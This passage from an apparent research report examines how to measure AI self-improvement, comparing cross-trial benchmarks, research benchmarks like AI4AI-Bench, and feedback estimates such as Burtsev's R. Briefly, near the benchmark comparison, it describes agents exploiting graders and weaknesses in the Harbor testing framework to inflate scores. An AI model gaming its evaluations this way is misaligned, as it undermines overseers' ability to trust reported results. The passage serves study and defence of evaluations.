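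The conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers. The assumed return to research comes from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold each year. If it does, and effort still triples, the dividing line falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If AI had only doubled productivity, each point would have added about 4%, which is too little under either estimate. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose and says that a substantial acceleration remains possible.

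Bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration that had begun. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots picking apples, reflecting the common observation that agents have so far taken the low-hanging fruit. The uneven results of AI4AI-Bench fit this picture, though ten tasks are limited evidence about research as a whole.

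Progress could also accelerate only in narrow abilities, such as optimizing code for a benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues think agents with these abilities might be worse at finding ways for models to learn efficiently in new environments. If the agents did find such a way, narrow progress could quickly become broad. Cross-trial benchmarks could then show whether automated research was producing models that learn better, which is not the reason usually given for using them.

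A rising score of either kind can't show that feedback is sustaining itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this clear with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = (share of a research gain that reaches the next system) × (research productivity it adds) ÷ (rate at which further progress gets harder)

When R is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation to the next. More staff or computing power can make progress fast even while R stays below 1, and R can pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating. To measure R, researchers must follow improvements through successive generations of models. Burtsev finds that current research benchmarks measure parts of the loop but not how a better research model affects later development.

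### Two kinds of benchmark compared

Cross-trial and research benchmarks have different weaknesses, and the laboratories' own figures have others:

| | Cross-trial benchmarks | Research benchmarks | Laboratories' own measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they capture | Improvement through experience of unfamiliar tasks | Success at improving models or code, with knowledge, engineering and learning combined | Use of AI in real development, and its perceived value |
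| Cost | Moderate for short text games, but about $26,000 for one ARC-AGI-3 run | Up to 16 GPU-hours per AI4AI-Bench attempt; eight days for the main AIDE² run | Low for a company that already keeps the records |
| Independence | Outsiders can run the tests | Outsiders can run them if they can afford the computing | Outsiders can rarely check the data |
| Ease of gaming | Developers can train on similar games | Developers can train on similar tasks, and agents can exploit the grader | The company chooses the definitions and what to publish |

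Research benchmarks are closer to the work of self-improvement than text games are, but they are harder to grade. An agent that writes its own training or testing code has more chances to interfere with the score than one playing a text game with fixed commands. Zhou and colleagues found weaknesses that agents could exploit in Harbor, the testing framework that RSI-Env and RSIGym also use, and built an extension that blocked every attack they tried.

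The laboratories have the most relevant data and the strongest interest in how it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that laboratories could publish without giving away their methods, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders could use these figures to estimate the strength of the feedback, which they cannot do from the share of work that Claude leads.

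If learning across trials is important for research, agents that do well on one kind of benchmark should tend to do well on the other. Four models took part in both AI4AI-Bench and the text games of Li and colleagues, which allows a crude comparison:

| Model | Learning gain in the text games, all in OpenCode | Highest reported learning gain in any harness | Mean score on AI4AI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
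| Claude Opus 5 | 21.3 | 27.1 (Claude Code) | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.5 | 22.2 (Codex) | 0.191 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.1 | 17.1 (OpenCode) | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.7 | 15.7 (OpenCode) | 0.145 |

The models rank in the same order in the last two columns, and AI4AI-Bench also ran Opus 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex. But when all four models play the text games in OpenCode, Sol drops from second to last. The order also changes at the highest reasoning setting on AI4AI-Bench, where Sol scores 0.245 and Opus 5 scores 0.225. Four models are far too few to establish a relationship between the two tests, and a generally stronger model would probably do better on both even if learning across trials contributed nothing to research.

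A better test would keep the backbone fixed, change only how the agent learns from its earlier attempts, and measure whether its research improves. AIDE² came close. Its final agent used the same backbone as the original, kept a much shorter record of its attempts, and did better research at the same cost. Because the agent's search strategy also changed, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better learning.
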